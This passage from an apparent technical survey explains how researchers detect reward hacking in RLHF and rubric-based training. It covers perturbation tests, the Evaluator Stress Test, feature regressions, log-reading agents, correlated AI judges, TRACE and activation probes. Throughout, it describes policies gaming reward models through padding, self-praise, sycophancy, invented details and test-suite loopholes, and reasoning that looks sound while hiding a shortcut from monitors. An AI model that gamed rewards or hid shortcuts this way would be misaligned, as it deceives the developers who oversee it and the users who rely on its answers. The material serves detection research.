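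Fein and colleagues reduced the first two biases by removing a single direction from the reward model's internal representation, such as the average difference between padded and short answers. This barely changed accuracy on RewardBench 2. The method did not work for sycophancy, because reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with right ones or caused other problems. A perturbation test can therefore reveal a bias that has no simple correction. Most of these results come from questions with checkable answers, so the biases may differ in size on open-ended requests.

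Averages over many kinds of prompt can hide a bias. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) tested how formatting affects scores from Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model. Adding a list raised the score by an average of only 0.02 across a broad mix of prompts, but by 2.30 on requests for everyday how-to guides. A list of steps often suits a how-to guide, so finding out how much of the 2.30 is excessive requires a comparison with raters' choices.

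### The Evaluator Stress Test

A developer who wants an automatic alarm has to turn these score changes into a rule. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, propose one that compares two kinds of edit. For each answer, their system writes five format variants, for example by turning paragraphs into bullet points or removing headers, and keeps the length within 5%. It also writes five content variants, which paraphrase the answer or extract its key information but keep the layout. If s(y) is the score of the original answer, then

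- Δ_format = s(y) − average score of the format variants;
- Δ_content = s(y) − average score of the content variants;
- G = Δ_format / (Δ_format + Δ_content + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The system flags an answer when G exceeds 0.6, a threshold chosen on human-labeled examples.

In one published example, the judge scored an answer 8.1 out of 10 and people scored it 7.9. Δ_format is 0.08 and Δ_content is 0.15, so G is about 0.35, which does not trigger the alarm. In another, the judge scored the answer 8.2 and people scored it 5.1. Δ_format is 0.31 and Δ_content is −0.12, so G is about 1.6, which triggers the alarm but lies outside the range of 0 to 1 that Akter and colleagues give for G. If Δ_content had been −0.40, G would have been negative and would not have triggered the alarm. A developer should therefore look at both differences as well as the ratio.

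The variants must pass an automatic audit of their meaning. Each variant's sentence embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning, must have a cosine similarity above 0.85 with the original's. A second model must also give a probability above 0.7 that each version implies the other, and summaries must keep most of the key names and entities. About 94% of format variants and 92% of content variants passed. The audit matters because the share of sound answers that set off the alarm rose from 6.2% to 18.3% when format variants failed it. The audit is imperfect, though, and people who checked a sample found that about 13% of the variants differed in meaning from the original.

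The audit also weakens the comparison between format and content, because content variants must keep the original meaning and so mostly change the wording, not the quality. A good reward model should give a paraphrase almost the same score as the original. Δ_content would then be close to zero, and even a slight, justified preference for a clear layout could push G towards 1. Variants with a deliberate error or a missing step would make a better comparison, as the correction about ice did in the invented example.

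The language-model data consists of 1,200 pairs of answers, 300 from each of four tasks: summarization, following instructions, safety and long answers with citations. The researchers trained two sizes of Llama 3 with DPO or RLHF, used GPT-4 or a Llama model as the judge, and sampled answers at ten checkpoints. Three people labeled each pair. Akter and colleagues report a precision of 74.2% (the share of alarms that were right) and a recall of 78.6% (the share of affected answers caught). These figures match the result for one combination of task, model, training method and judge. For all 1,200 pairs, several other tables in the paper give a precision of 71.7% and a recall of 75.2%.

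Both sets of figures describe the style test working together with two other detectors. One tracks how well the judge's scores correlate with human ratings, and the other tracks whether correct answers rest on valid reasoning. Removing the style test lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.734 to 0.694, so the test helps, but most of the performance remains without it.

The paper also reports 78.4% precision and 81.7% recall on 2,156 expert-labeled episodes of reinforcement learning in games, simulated robots and navigation tasks. Those results come from six different detectors, which, for example, compare the reward with a known true objective or look for odd sequences of actions. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) had already reported the same figures for these detectors in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*. The figures are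 not evidence that changing an answer's style can detect a failure of RLHF.

The reported warning came a median of three checkpoints before people noticeably preferred other answers (interquartile range two to four). A fall in the correlation between the judge and human raters triggered this warning, so detecting it requires human ratings during training. With GPT-4 as the judge, the correlation fell from 0.84 at the first checkpoint to 0.61 at the tenth, and the detector reacted at the fourth. That timing is hard to reconcile with the paper's own protocol, which reserves the first five checkpoints for calibration and raises no alarms in them. It is unknown how early the style test alone would give a warning.

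Used alone, the style test caught 76.4% of cases that depended on format, but only 18.3% of fabricated citations, 14.2% of confident hallucinations and 11.7% of sycophantic agreement. It can miss these errors because a false claim can earn the same excess reward in paragraphs as in bullet points. The correlation detector caught 67% to 71% of these cases, which again depended on human ratings.

### Why most alarms can be false

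Precision depends on how common the problem is. In Akter and colleagues' data, about 17% of answers were affected, but a developer trying to catch a failure early will be looking for a rarer problem. Suppose 2% of 10,000 answers are affected, recall is 78.6%, and 10% of sound answers trigger an alarm. The detector catches 157 of the 200 affected answers but also flags 980 of the 9,800 sound ones, so only about 14% of its 1,137 alarms are correct.

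The next table repeats the calculation for other assumptions. The 6.2% is the false-positive rate that Akter and colleagues report.

| Share of answers affected | Alarms that are right, with 10% false positives | Alarms that are right, with 6.2% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 17.1% | 62% | 72% |
| 2% | 14% | 21% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.3% |

Someone who reads the flagged answers will mostly find nothing wrong and may start ignoring the alarm. The share of answers flagged can still be useful, because it rises as more answers are affected. If 10% of unaffected answers are wrongly flagged, the total share flagged is 11.4% when 2% of answers are affected and 16.9% when 10% are. With 2,000 answers per checkpoint, chance alone would rarely produce such a rise. A harmless new layout could also cause one, so raters should check a random sample of the flagged answers before the developer stops the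 run.

### Estimating what each feature earns

A regression can estimate the payment for many features at once without rewriting any answers. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, applied one to the 160,800 pairs in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. GPT-4 Turbo labeled each text for 19 features. Two were targets that the training was meant to teach, helpfulness and harmlessness, and the other 17 were "spoilers" such as eloquence and positive sentiment. The researchers then fitted

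score = α + Σ β_f · (1 if the text has feature f, otherwise 0) + error,

with a separate α for each prompt, so that the comparison is between answers to the same prompt. The coefficient β_f is the feature imprint. It estimates how many points the feature adds when the other listed features stay the same.

In a small open reward model, the imprint of harmlessness was −0.85 without training on the HH-RLHF data and 2.09 with it, while the imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Training moved the scores in the intended direction, but eloquent answers still tended to score higher. The method can't establish that eloquence itself raised the scores, because eloquent answers may also contain better advice that none of the 19 labels records.

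Alignment resistance is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the answer the rater rejected above the one the rater chose. It was 43% when the model was trained without the HH-RLHF data and still 26% when trained with it, even though that training included the comparisons being scored. (The abstract links the 26% to pairs where GPT-4 Turbo disagreed with the raters, but the calculation covers all pairs.) The model ranked 18% of pairs against the rater's choice both with and without the data, and another 8% only with it.

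Not all of these disagreements are faults in the reward model. GPT-4 Turbo found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness in 73% of the pairs. When it did prefer one answer, it agreed with the human rater on 86% of the pairs that the reward model ranked correctly both times, but on only 34% of the pairs that the reward model ranked wrongly both times. Some of the human labels may be wrong, or the two models may make the same errors. A developer would need careful new judgments of these pairs to tell which.

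To measure alignment robustness, Revel and colleagues used a language model to change the tone of a random 1% of the pairs while keeping the meaning. Agreement with the raters fell from 74% to 71%. Only changes in sentiment had a statistically significant effect. The odds that a correctly ranked pair became misranked were 13% higher when the chosen answer became less positive, and 12% higher when the rejected answer became more positive. These effects are small, but a policy could raise its score on every answer by sounding more cheerful.

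### Win rates at equal length and style

Developers can apply the same idea to comparisons between two models. A length-controlled win rate, such as the one that AlpacaEval reports, estimates how often a model would win if its answers were as long as its rival's. A simple version fits

P(new model wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ + γ·L)),

where L is the difference in length, γ is the effect of length and θ is the advantage that remains when L is zero. Suppose L is in hundreds of words and the fit gives θ = 0.1 and γ = 0.3. The new model wins 60% of comparisons in which its answer is 100 words longer, but only 52% at equal length. A style-controlled win rate adds terms for features such as headers, lists and bold text.

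If the ordinary win rate rises during training while the controlled one stays flat, the model is probably winning through length or style. The calculation needs pairs whose length differences vary. If the new model's answers were always exactly 100 words longer, any combination of θ and γ that added up to 0.4 would fit equally well.

Controlling for style can also hide real improvements. If the new answers are longer because they explain a step that the old ones left out, a length control attributes part of the explanation's benefit to length. A controlled win rate is therefore more useful alongside the ordinary one than in place of it. It also corrects only for the features in its formula, so a model that wins through unjustified confidence would keep its advantage if the formula omits confidence.

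### Features that nobody listed

A developer can test for a bias only after thinking of it. Few would have put triple spaces between words on a list, yet Wang and colleagues found that Skywork-V2-8B often scores answers higher with them. They found this by automating the search:

1. Several language models answer prompts on one topic, and the reward model scores the answers.
2. Another language model reads the answers and scores, and proposes features that seem more common in the high-scoring ones.
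3. A rewriting model adds or removes each feature with as few other changes as possible. The reward model scores both versions, and an AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, picks the better one.
4. The search keeps the features that the reward model favors most and the judge likes least, generates variations on them, and repeats the test.

The triple spaces began with a typing error in one sampled answer. The first proposal was spelling mistakes, which lowered the score. Variations on that proposal led to extra spacing, which raised the score.

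The search covered 20 topics and produced 17 candidate biases, 10 of which held up on new prompts with three different rewriting models. More worryingly, when questions were about events that never happened, adding plausible invented details to the answers raised the score by 2.52 on average. That increase implies that raters would prefer the version with invented details about 93% of the time, but the judge preferred it in only 16% of comparisons.

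Whether a feature counts as a bias depends on the judge, although the researchers also reviewed the candidates by hand. One of the ten features is suggesting that people distressed by a conspiracy theory speak to a mental health professional, which many would consider good advice. Having people compare the two versions would be a better way to decide what to correct.

The search can also miss features. When Wang and colleagues planted known biases, the search found them most reliably if a moderate share of the sampled answers had the feature. Answers sampled early in training may lack a habit that the policy develops later, so the developer should repeat the search on the current policy's answers. Conversely, a policy may never write with triple spaces and so never exploit that bias.

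*RewardExplainer* (2026) also generates candidate explanations and tests them by rewriting answers. From 50 pairs of answers scored by a Mistral-based reward model, it identified six possible biases, including redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and numerical statements of uncertainty. With so few pairs, these are hypotheses to test on more data.

Researchers can also examine the inside of a reward model with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) uses GPT-4o to describe each feature from the texts that activate it, and sorts features by whether they go with answers that people prefer or reject. If a feature raises the score but goes with rejected answers, that suggests the reward model differs from the raters. A feature that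 raises the score and goes with preferred answers could be a real virtue or something that misleads the raters.

Researchers have also applied sparse autoencoders directly to preference data, as in *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva et al., 2025). This can reveal what raters rewarded before anyone trains a reward model on their choices. But the method doesn't always find useful biases, and Wang and colleagues had less success with it than with their own search.

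Sparse autoencoders can also help check the rewrites used in perturbation tests. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* (Riggs and Brinkmann, 2024) gives the example of shortening an answer and accidentally removing a sentence's final punctuation. If the score falls, the missing punctuation may be the cause. Comparing the active features before and after the edit can reveal such side effects if the autoencoder has learned the relevant features.

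## Finding the onset in training logs

A training log may contain only each prompt, the answer, the training step and the score. Working with it is simpler than running the Evaluator Stress Test, which requires sending altered answers back to the judge, or using activation monitors, which require access to the policy's internal states. If the log is enough to show when the policy began to exploit its reward, the developer can return to an earlier checkpoint and correct the reward.

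To test this, researchers need runs whose onset they already know. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) produced such runs in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* using CHERRL, a training environment that adds a known bias to an AI judge. The judge scores answers against a rubric (a written list of criteria), so CHERRL has no reward model fitted to human comparisons. The results are still relevant to RLHF. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) treat both kinds of reward as simplified substitutes for what people want, and note that an AI judge's blind spots carry over into the reward.

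### Adding a known bias

In CHERRL, the policy trains on

proxy reward = clean score + α · b.

An AI judge applies the rubric and gives each answer a clean score from 0 to 1. A separate AI judge looks for one chosen feature, such as self-praise, and sets b to 1 if it finds the feature and to 0 otherwise. In the main experiments α was 0.5, so an answer with a clean score of 0.6 that praises itself gets a reward of 1.1, which is higher than the reward for a better answer with a clean score of 0.9 and no self-praise. The experimenters record both parts of the reward, so they can see the clean score stall or fall while the proxy reward rises.

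Wang, Hao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, using GRPO. They used two datasets, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medical questions. On each one they tried four biases, one per run: particular words, a warm tone, self-praise and a fixed layout. They define the onset as the earliest step at which two conditions hold together:

- **Reward gap:** the average proxy reward exceeds the average clean score by a set amount.
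- **Shortcut prevalence:** a set share of the answers with a proxy reward of at least 0.99 contain the feature, according to fixed text-matching rules.

They smoothed both measures over five steps and tried every combination of three thresholds for the gap (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) and four for prevalence (15%, 20%, 25% and 30%). They took the most common result across the 12 combinations as the onset, and the earliest and latest results as its range.

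The reward formula makes the gap equal to α times the share of answers that earn the bonus. A gap of 0.10 means that 20% of answers earn it, whatever their quality. The onset therefore marks when the shortcut became common, which may be before or after quality starts to fall.

Exploitation appeared in six of the eight settings:

| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Onset (range) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
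| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 0.53 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Layout | 301 (301–443) | 0.86 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 116 (115–161) | 1.09 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 91 (91–95) | 0.91 |
| HealthBench | Warm tone | 68 (68–79) | 1.02 |

It did not appear for a warm tone on VerInstruct or for the fixed layout on HealthBench. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect these features are so rare in answers to such prompts that the policy would have had to train longer to find the bonus.

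The clean score excludes the added bonus but may have other biases. It comes from Qwen3.5-27B, the same model that detects the feature. Two of the researchers scored answers from 24 training steps by hand, and their scores differed from the clean score by an average of 0.095 points. That is close enough to track large changes, but small declines could be scoring errors by the model.

### Why some biases take hold sooner

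The last column of the table compares how often the feature appeared in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. An answer counts as good if its clean score is above 0.5. If p is the share of good answers with the feature and q the share of other answers with it, the odds ratio is

[p / (1 − p)] / [q / (1 − q)].

Suppose 10% of good answers and 15% of other answers contain self-praise. The odds are 0.11 and 0.18, so the odds ratio is about 0.63. A ratio above 1 would mean the feature is more common in good answers.

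The policy generally learned biases with higher odds ratios sooner. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that when a feature often occurs in good answers, training reinforces it along with whatever made those answers good. If it occurs mostly in bad answers, training for quality discourages it, and the policy needs more exploration to discover the bonus.

Six runs are little evidence for this explanation, and further runs with other values of α weaken it. At both 0.3 and 1.0, the word bias on HealthBench had a lower odds ratio than the layout bias on VerInstruct but took hold far sooner (step 133 against 316, and step 70 against 262), although the researchers say the pattern held at every value they tried. The two datasets differ in many other ways, so this doesn't refute the explanation, but a developer can't use the odds ratio to forecast an onset. *SimHack* (2026), which tries to predict onset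 before training begins, also found that the same starting policy began exploiting its reward at very different times under different training recipes, so the starting policy's rate of exploitation does not determine onset.

After the onset, a shortcut seems to spread faster the more easily the policy can produce it. When asked directly for each feature, Qwen3-4B produced the layout in 66% of attempts and the other three in at least 95%. The layout spread slowest, and changing α made almost no difference to its speed. By contrast, the share of HealthBench answers with the rewarded wording rose from 20% to 60% in 18 steps. A developer who saves a checkpoint every 100 steps could miss the whole rise.

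### An agent that reads the log

Wang, Hao and colleagues then built an agent to find the onset from the log alone. It is a language model with tools for reading answers, running calculations and keeping track of hypotheses. It receives the prompts, answers, steps, proxy rewards and rubrics, but not the clean scores or the identity of the bias. In a typical successful search, it does the following:

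1. It samples answers from early, middle and late checkpoints.
2. It proposes a habit that seems to have spread, such as closing with "feel free" to ask more.
3. It counts the habit at widely spaced checkpoints to find the interval where it becomes common.
4. It examines more closely spaced checkpoints within that interval.
5. It checks high-scoring answers around the suspected onset, then reports a step with its evidence. If no hypothesis survives, it raises no alarm.

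Comparing checkpoints helps because many shortcuts look harmless in a single answer. One medical answer that ends by inviting further questions is unremarkable, but if 3 of 50 answers end that way at step 20 and 35 of 50 do at step 120, the habit has spread. If those answers also score higher than other answers to the same prompts, the reward is a likely cause. A monitor that judges each step separately would miss the increase.

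The researchers tested the agent on the six runs with exploitation. For comparison, they gave the same log to general-purpose coding agents. They also tested monitors that read the policy's reasoning and answers one step at a time.

| Detector | Summed error in steps | Summed distance outside the onset ranges | Runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-reading agent with Qwen3.5-plus | 120 | 11 | 0 |
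| Log-reading agent with Qwen3.5-397B | 167 | 20 | 0 |
| Coding agent with Qwen3.5-plus | 198 | 80 | 0 |
| Coding agent with Claude Opus | 274 | 224 | 0 |
| One-step monitor | 217 (three runs) | 172 (three runs) | 3 |
| One-step monitor that also sees scores | 300 (three runs) | 255 (three runs) | 3 |

The best agent's average error was 20 steps. Most of that came from the layout run, where the agent chose step 383, 82 steps after the listed onset. The layout spread so gradually that this was still well inside the range. The agent's average error in the other five runs was under 8 steps. The one-step monitors missed all three HealthBench runs, and seeing the scores didn't help.

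The comparison with the monitors is somewhat unfair, because they read only three answers from each of 16 steps and used about a sixteenth as much text as the agent. The coding agent with Qwen3.5-plus is a better control because it used the same language model and a similar amount of text. Its error was still larger, so the search procedure probably matters too. In one of the researchers' early trials, for example, an agent with a different language model compared little more than the first and last checkpoints of the VerInstruct word run. It recognized the exploitation but dated it to step 631, the end of the run, instead of step 116.

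These results show that, after a run has finished, an agent can identify when an exploit began. A live monitor would have a harder task because it would have to flag the exploit while the behavior was still uncommon, without later checkpoints to confirm it. The test also included no healthy runs, so it is unknown how often a harmless change of style would trigger a false alarm.

The agent also has to decide which habits are undesirable. The log doesn't show whether users liked the invitation to ask more, so the agent relies on its own language model to judge that it is a shortcut. The agent can also misidentify the habit even when it dates the onset almost correctly. In the HealthBench run that rewarded a warm tone, it came within 7 steps of the onset but concluded that the model was padding its responses with comments about the answer itself.

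All of these runs used one small policy and one added bias at a time, and the biases were easy to see in the text. A real judge may have several biases that grow together, and an increase in subtle factual errors might not produce a phrase or layout that can be counted.

### When a second AI judge shares the bias

After training, Wang, Hao and colleagues tested each policy on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark where an AI judge compares pairs of answers, and on a benchmark for the policy's own subject. This was IFBench for the policies trained on VerInstruct and HealthBench for the others.

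| Training data | Added bias | Subject benchmark | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | None | 33.3 | 8.5 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 27.3 | 9.5 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 23.7 | 10.5 |
| VerInstruct | Layout | 27.3 | 7.0 |
| HealthBench | None | 47.4 | 10.6 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 44.4 | 10.5 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 36.1 | 8.5 |
| HealthBench | Warm tone | 43.2 | 10.7 |

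Every added bias lowered the score on the subject benchmark, but several policies lost little or nothing on Arena-Hard. The policy that learned to praise itself on VerInstruct scored almost 10 points lower on IFBench than the one trained without a bias, yet 2 points higher on Arena-Hard. The researchers suggest that Arena-Hard's judge gives higher scores for some of the same features as the biased reward.

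They did not test this explanation, and the results only partly fit it. Self-praise learned on HealthBench lowered the Arena-Hard score by 2 points, and a difference this small could be noise. If the explanation is right, a developer who checks a run with another AI judge may see a good score because both judges make the same mistake.

Other studies show that AI judges do share many errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested judges on pairs of answers with trusted labels. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they provide about as much evidence as

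n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies, and each picked the right answer in 91% to 93% of pairs. Their error correlation was 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges. If two judges are each wrong on 8% of pairs, a correlation of 0.56 means that when one is wrong, the other is wrong about 60% of the time. With independent errors, it would be wrong 8% of the time.

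A larger panel doesn't solve the problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and all nine were wrong on 5.1% of items. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and another kind of automatic judge. Judges of different ability may share fewer errors. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six frontier ones, the panel went from the equivalent of 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. But on one of their two datasets, the mixed panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three frontier judges from different companies.

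These studies measured errors on fixed sets of questions or answers, so they don't show how often judges agree about answers from a policy that has learned to exploit one of the judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers they would also have given. A policy in training is often weaker than its judge, so a high score may partly reflect mistakes they share.

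A second judge can still reveal that a model is exploiting the training judge, provided the second judge does not reward the same behavior. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) added no bias and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, also graded the model's answers to separate test questions. The score from Sonnet peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini on the same answers kept rising to 72%.

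Yang and colleagues note that a judge that is always too strict by the same amount can't cause such a divergence. A judge that consistently penalizes bullet points could, because its score would fall as the policy used more of them. The researchers acknowledge that the divergence alone doesn't rule out errors that change with the policy, so they examined which criteria GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited and how the answers had changed. They found signs of template-like shortcuts. A divergence between two judges is a good reason to inspect the answers, but continued agreement is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

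The second judge's instructions also matter. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used a panel of three frontier judges to compare a trained medical model with its starting model. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they were given the training rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they weren't. The trained answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something, so it did little to penalize these faults. A second judge that uses the training rubric can catch errors in applying it, but will probably miss what the rubric leaves out.

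### Signals from the policy's own probabilities and reasoning

Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a signal that uses no judge, the self-internalization gap. At each checkpoint, they put the rubric in the policy's instructions and had it write ten answers to each of 300 prompts. They then computed the average log-probability per token that the same policy gives these answers without the rubric, and subtracted the average it gives them with the rubric. The gap is normally negative, and it moves towards zero as the policy comes to answer prompts without the rubric as it would with it.

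In four runs, this signal correlated with the frontier panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97. When GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward, the signal peaked partway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The training score kept rising until the end or nearly so. The method gave a useful stopping point without a second judge. It requires saved checkpoints and a written rubric, which ordinary RLHF doesn't have. The researchers ran each setting once and do not rule out errors that their panel shares with the training judges.

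Models that write out their reasoning before answering offer another signal. The reasoning can look sound even when the answer came from a shortcut, so a monitor that reads it may find nothing wrong. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) test how much of the reasoning the model needed in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* Their method, TRACE, cuts the reasoning off at several points, forces the model to answer, and measures the average reward at each point. The TRACE score is the area under the curve of reward against the share of reasoning kept.

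In this invented example, both models reach the full reward in the end:

| Share of reasoning kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | TRACE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that solves the problem | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.38 |
| Model that uses a shortcut | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.93 |

The second model could earn most of the reward before it had done any reasoning, so the reasoning probably didn't produce its answer. The method assumes that the starting policy doesn't use shortcuts, so it flags responses that score above that policy's average.

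The researchers planted shortcuts in mathematics and programming tasks, including a correct answer disguised as a problem number and a reward that accepted any negative number. In a mathematics run, the TRACE score rose sharply when the model began to exploit the shortcut, and it stayed low in a run without one. Reasoning length and KL divergence rose similarly in both runs, so neither could be used to find the onset. With a 3-billion-parameter policy and the disguised answers, TRACE reached an F1 score near 1.0, compared with about 0.7 for a 72-billion-parameter monitor that read the reasoning. In programming, TRACE reached about 0.6, while a 32-billion-parameter monitor stayed below 0.1.

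TRACE can also help a developer find an unknown shortcut. The researchers grouped responses by TRACE score and asked a language model to compare the groups, and the model identified the problem numbers as the source of the leak. The method is less reliable if the starting policy already uses shortcuts, because that raises the detection threshold. A model that keeps reasoning after it has found the answer can also cause a false alarm. One small model stopped writing any reasoning when it exploited the reward, so TRACE had no reasoning to truncate.

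Many requests for which developers use RLHF need little reasoning. A model may write a good birthday message immediately, so a high reward at the first cut in its reasoning would not indicate a shortcut. Wang, Joshi and colleagues give flattery learned from a biased reward model as an example of hidden exploitation, but their experiments cover only mathematics and programming.

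## Internal probes and audits of the trained model

TRACE catches some shortcuts that look sound in a policy's written reasoning, but it uses only the policy's outputs. A developer with the policy's weights can also look inside the network. Some researchers train probes to recognize exploitation from the network's internal activity. Others run audits, in which people or AI agents search a finished model for hidden behavior.

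### What a probe measures

As a policy reads or writes a token, each layer of the network produces a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input. To build one, a developer gathers examples labeled as exploiting the reward or as sound, records the policy's activations on each, and fits

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where h is the list of activations, w·h is their weighted sum, b is a constant and p is the estimated probability of exploitation. Fitting changes w and b but leaves the policy alone.

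A simple way to choose the probe's weights is to subtract the average activations of the sound examples from those of the exploiting ones. Suppose a network had only two activations, averaging (4, 1) when it exploits the reward and (1, 1) when it doesn't. The weights would be (3, 0), so the probe's score would depend only on the first activation. It would flag an answer with activations of (3.5, 7) but miss a different exploit that changed only the second activation.

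Researchers often report a probe's performance as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the probe gives a random bad answer a higher score than a random good one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If three bad answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three good ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the bad answer scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89.

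As with the Evaluator Stress Test, most of a probe's alarms can be false when bad answers are rare, even if its AUROC is high. If the scores of good and bad answers follow bell curves of equal width, a probe with an AUROC of 0.90 can catch 57% of the bad answers while flagging 5% of the good ones. When 1% of answers are bad, only about one in ten of its alarms will be correct.

### Monitoring activations as the model writes

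In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) built a monitor for three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned a control version of each model on ordinary instructions and another on School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of answers that exploit weak evaluation criteria. They used sparse autoencoders to turn both versions' activations into features, then trained a linear classifier at each monitored layer to identify which version had produced them. The monitor averages the classifiers' probabilities over tokens and layers, and flags an answer if the average is at least 0.5.

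They then tested it on both versions of each model and on four others that it had never seen, which had trained on mixtures of the two datasets. GPT-4o's verdicts on the finished answers served as the ground truth for these F1 scores:

| Share of exploit examples in training | Falcon | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
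| 90% | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| 100% (used to build the monitor) | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.78 |

When a model reasons before answering, the monitor averages over the reasoning, so it can raise an alarm before the user sees an answer. In Llama, the signal was strongest early in the reasoning and then faded, while in Qwen it rose towards the end. A monitor that covered only the first hundred tokens might therefore work for Llama but fail for Qwen.

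The scores are less impressive than they look. Wilhelm and colleagues also report an F1 of 1.000 for the control versions, which have no exploits to catch. The usual F1 for exploits would be undefined or zero there, so the figures may also give credit for recognizing sound answers. The classifiers learned to recognize which dataset a version had trained on, and the two datasets probably differ in style as well as in exploitation. GPT-4o judged only the text of the answers, so agreement with it can't show that the monitor catches exploits a careful reader would miss.

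The experiment also differs greatly from RLHF, because the model learned the exploits from examples, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. A developer could build the same monitor only after collecting examples of the exploit, and a silent failure is one that nobody has noticed yet.

### Signs of exploitation before it becomes common

A second study, *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026), let exploitation develop as models learned to solve programming problems through reinforcement learning. The proxy reward was the share of tests passed in an incomplete test suite with three known loopholes. One of them let a program return an object that compares as equal to any expected answer. The gold score came from a complete test suite that was not used in training.

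The researchers measured a capability that they call PRIME, after the initials of the title. It has three components:

- **Correctness self-assessment:** the model can tell whether a program solves the problem.
- **Proxy recognition:** it can predict whether the flawed tests will accept the program.
- **Exploit reasoning:** it can identify how a program could pass those tests without solving the problem.

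At each checkpoint, they asked the policy direct questions about a fixed set of programs, and two AI judges scored its replies on each component from 0 to 5. They also built a probe for each component by subtracting average activations, as in the example with two numbers. In the main run, with a 14-billion-parameter model, the components appeared in order:

| Component | First appears in activations | First appears in replies to questions |
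|---|---|---|
| Correctness self-assessment | Step 22 | Step 27 |
| Proxy recognition | Step 43 | Step 47 |
| Exploit reasoning | Step 96 | Step 103 |

Sustained exploitation began around step 164. The researchers date its start to the first of two consecutive evaluations in which at least 25% of the policy's programs passed at least 80% of the flawed tests while scoring below 10% on the complete ones. They also computed a joint score, the share of known exploits for which the policy's replies earned at least 4 on all three components. This score passed 0.35 around step 124, giving about 40 steps of warning.

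The joint score also predicted later exploitation better than current behavior did. Among checkpoints where fewer than 5% of programs were exploits, the exploitation rate twenty steps later was 5% for those with a low joint score and 37% for those with a high one. About a third of the exploit reasoning that direct questions brought out did not appear in the policy's written reasoning.

The joint score passed its threshold 40 steps before exploitation became frequent, but quality had already begun to fall. The pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% near step 100, some 24 steps before the joint score passed its threshold, and later dropped to 12%. The first two components appeared before the peak, but they would be a poor reason to stop a run, because an honest programmer also needs to know whether a program works and what the tests check.

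The activation probes would have been hard to use during training. Beigi and colleagues computed the probe directions from labels at step 200, after exploitation had become dominant, and then applied them to earlier checkpoints. The probes had AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90, and 0.81 to 0.86 on types of exploit not used to build them, so probes from one run might help with the next. But someone would first have to recognize that the earlier run had gone wrong.

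A high joint score also doesn't mean the policy is currently misbehaving. When the researchers switched a policy to the gold reward at step 180, its exploitation rate fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but its joint score stayed at about 0.73. When they restored the flawed reward, sustained exploitation returned in 22 steps. The score seems to measure what the policy can exploit, so it is useful before further training but would cause false alarms if used to monitor behavior.

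With unit tests, the researchers knew every loophole in advance and could assemble programs that passed one suite and failed the other. With the learned preferences used in RLHF, a developer would need answers that the reward model is known to overscore. A policy might also learn to pad its answers without representing the difference between what the reward model scores highly and what people want, which would leave little for a PRIME probe to detect.

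### A probe that did not transfer to RLHF

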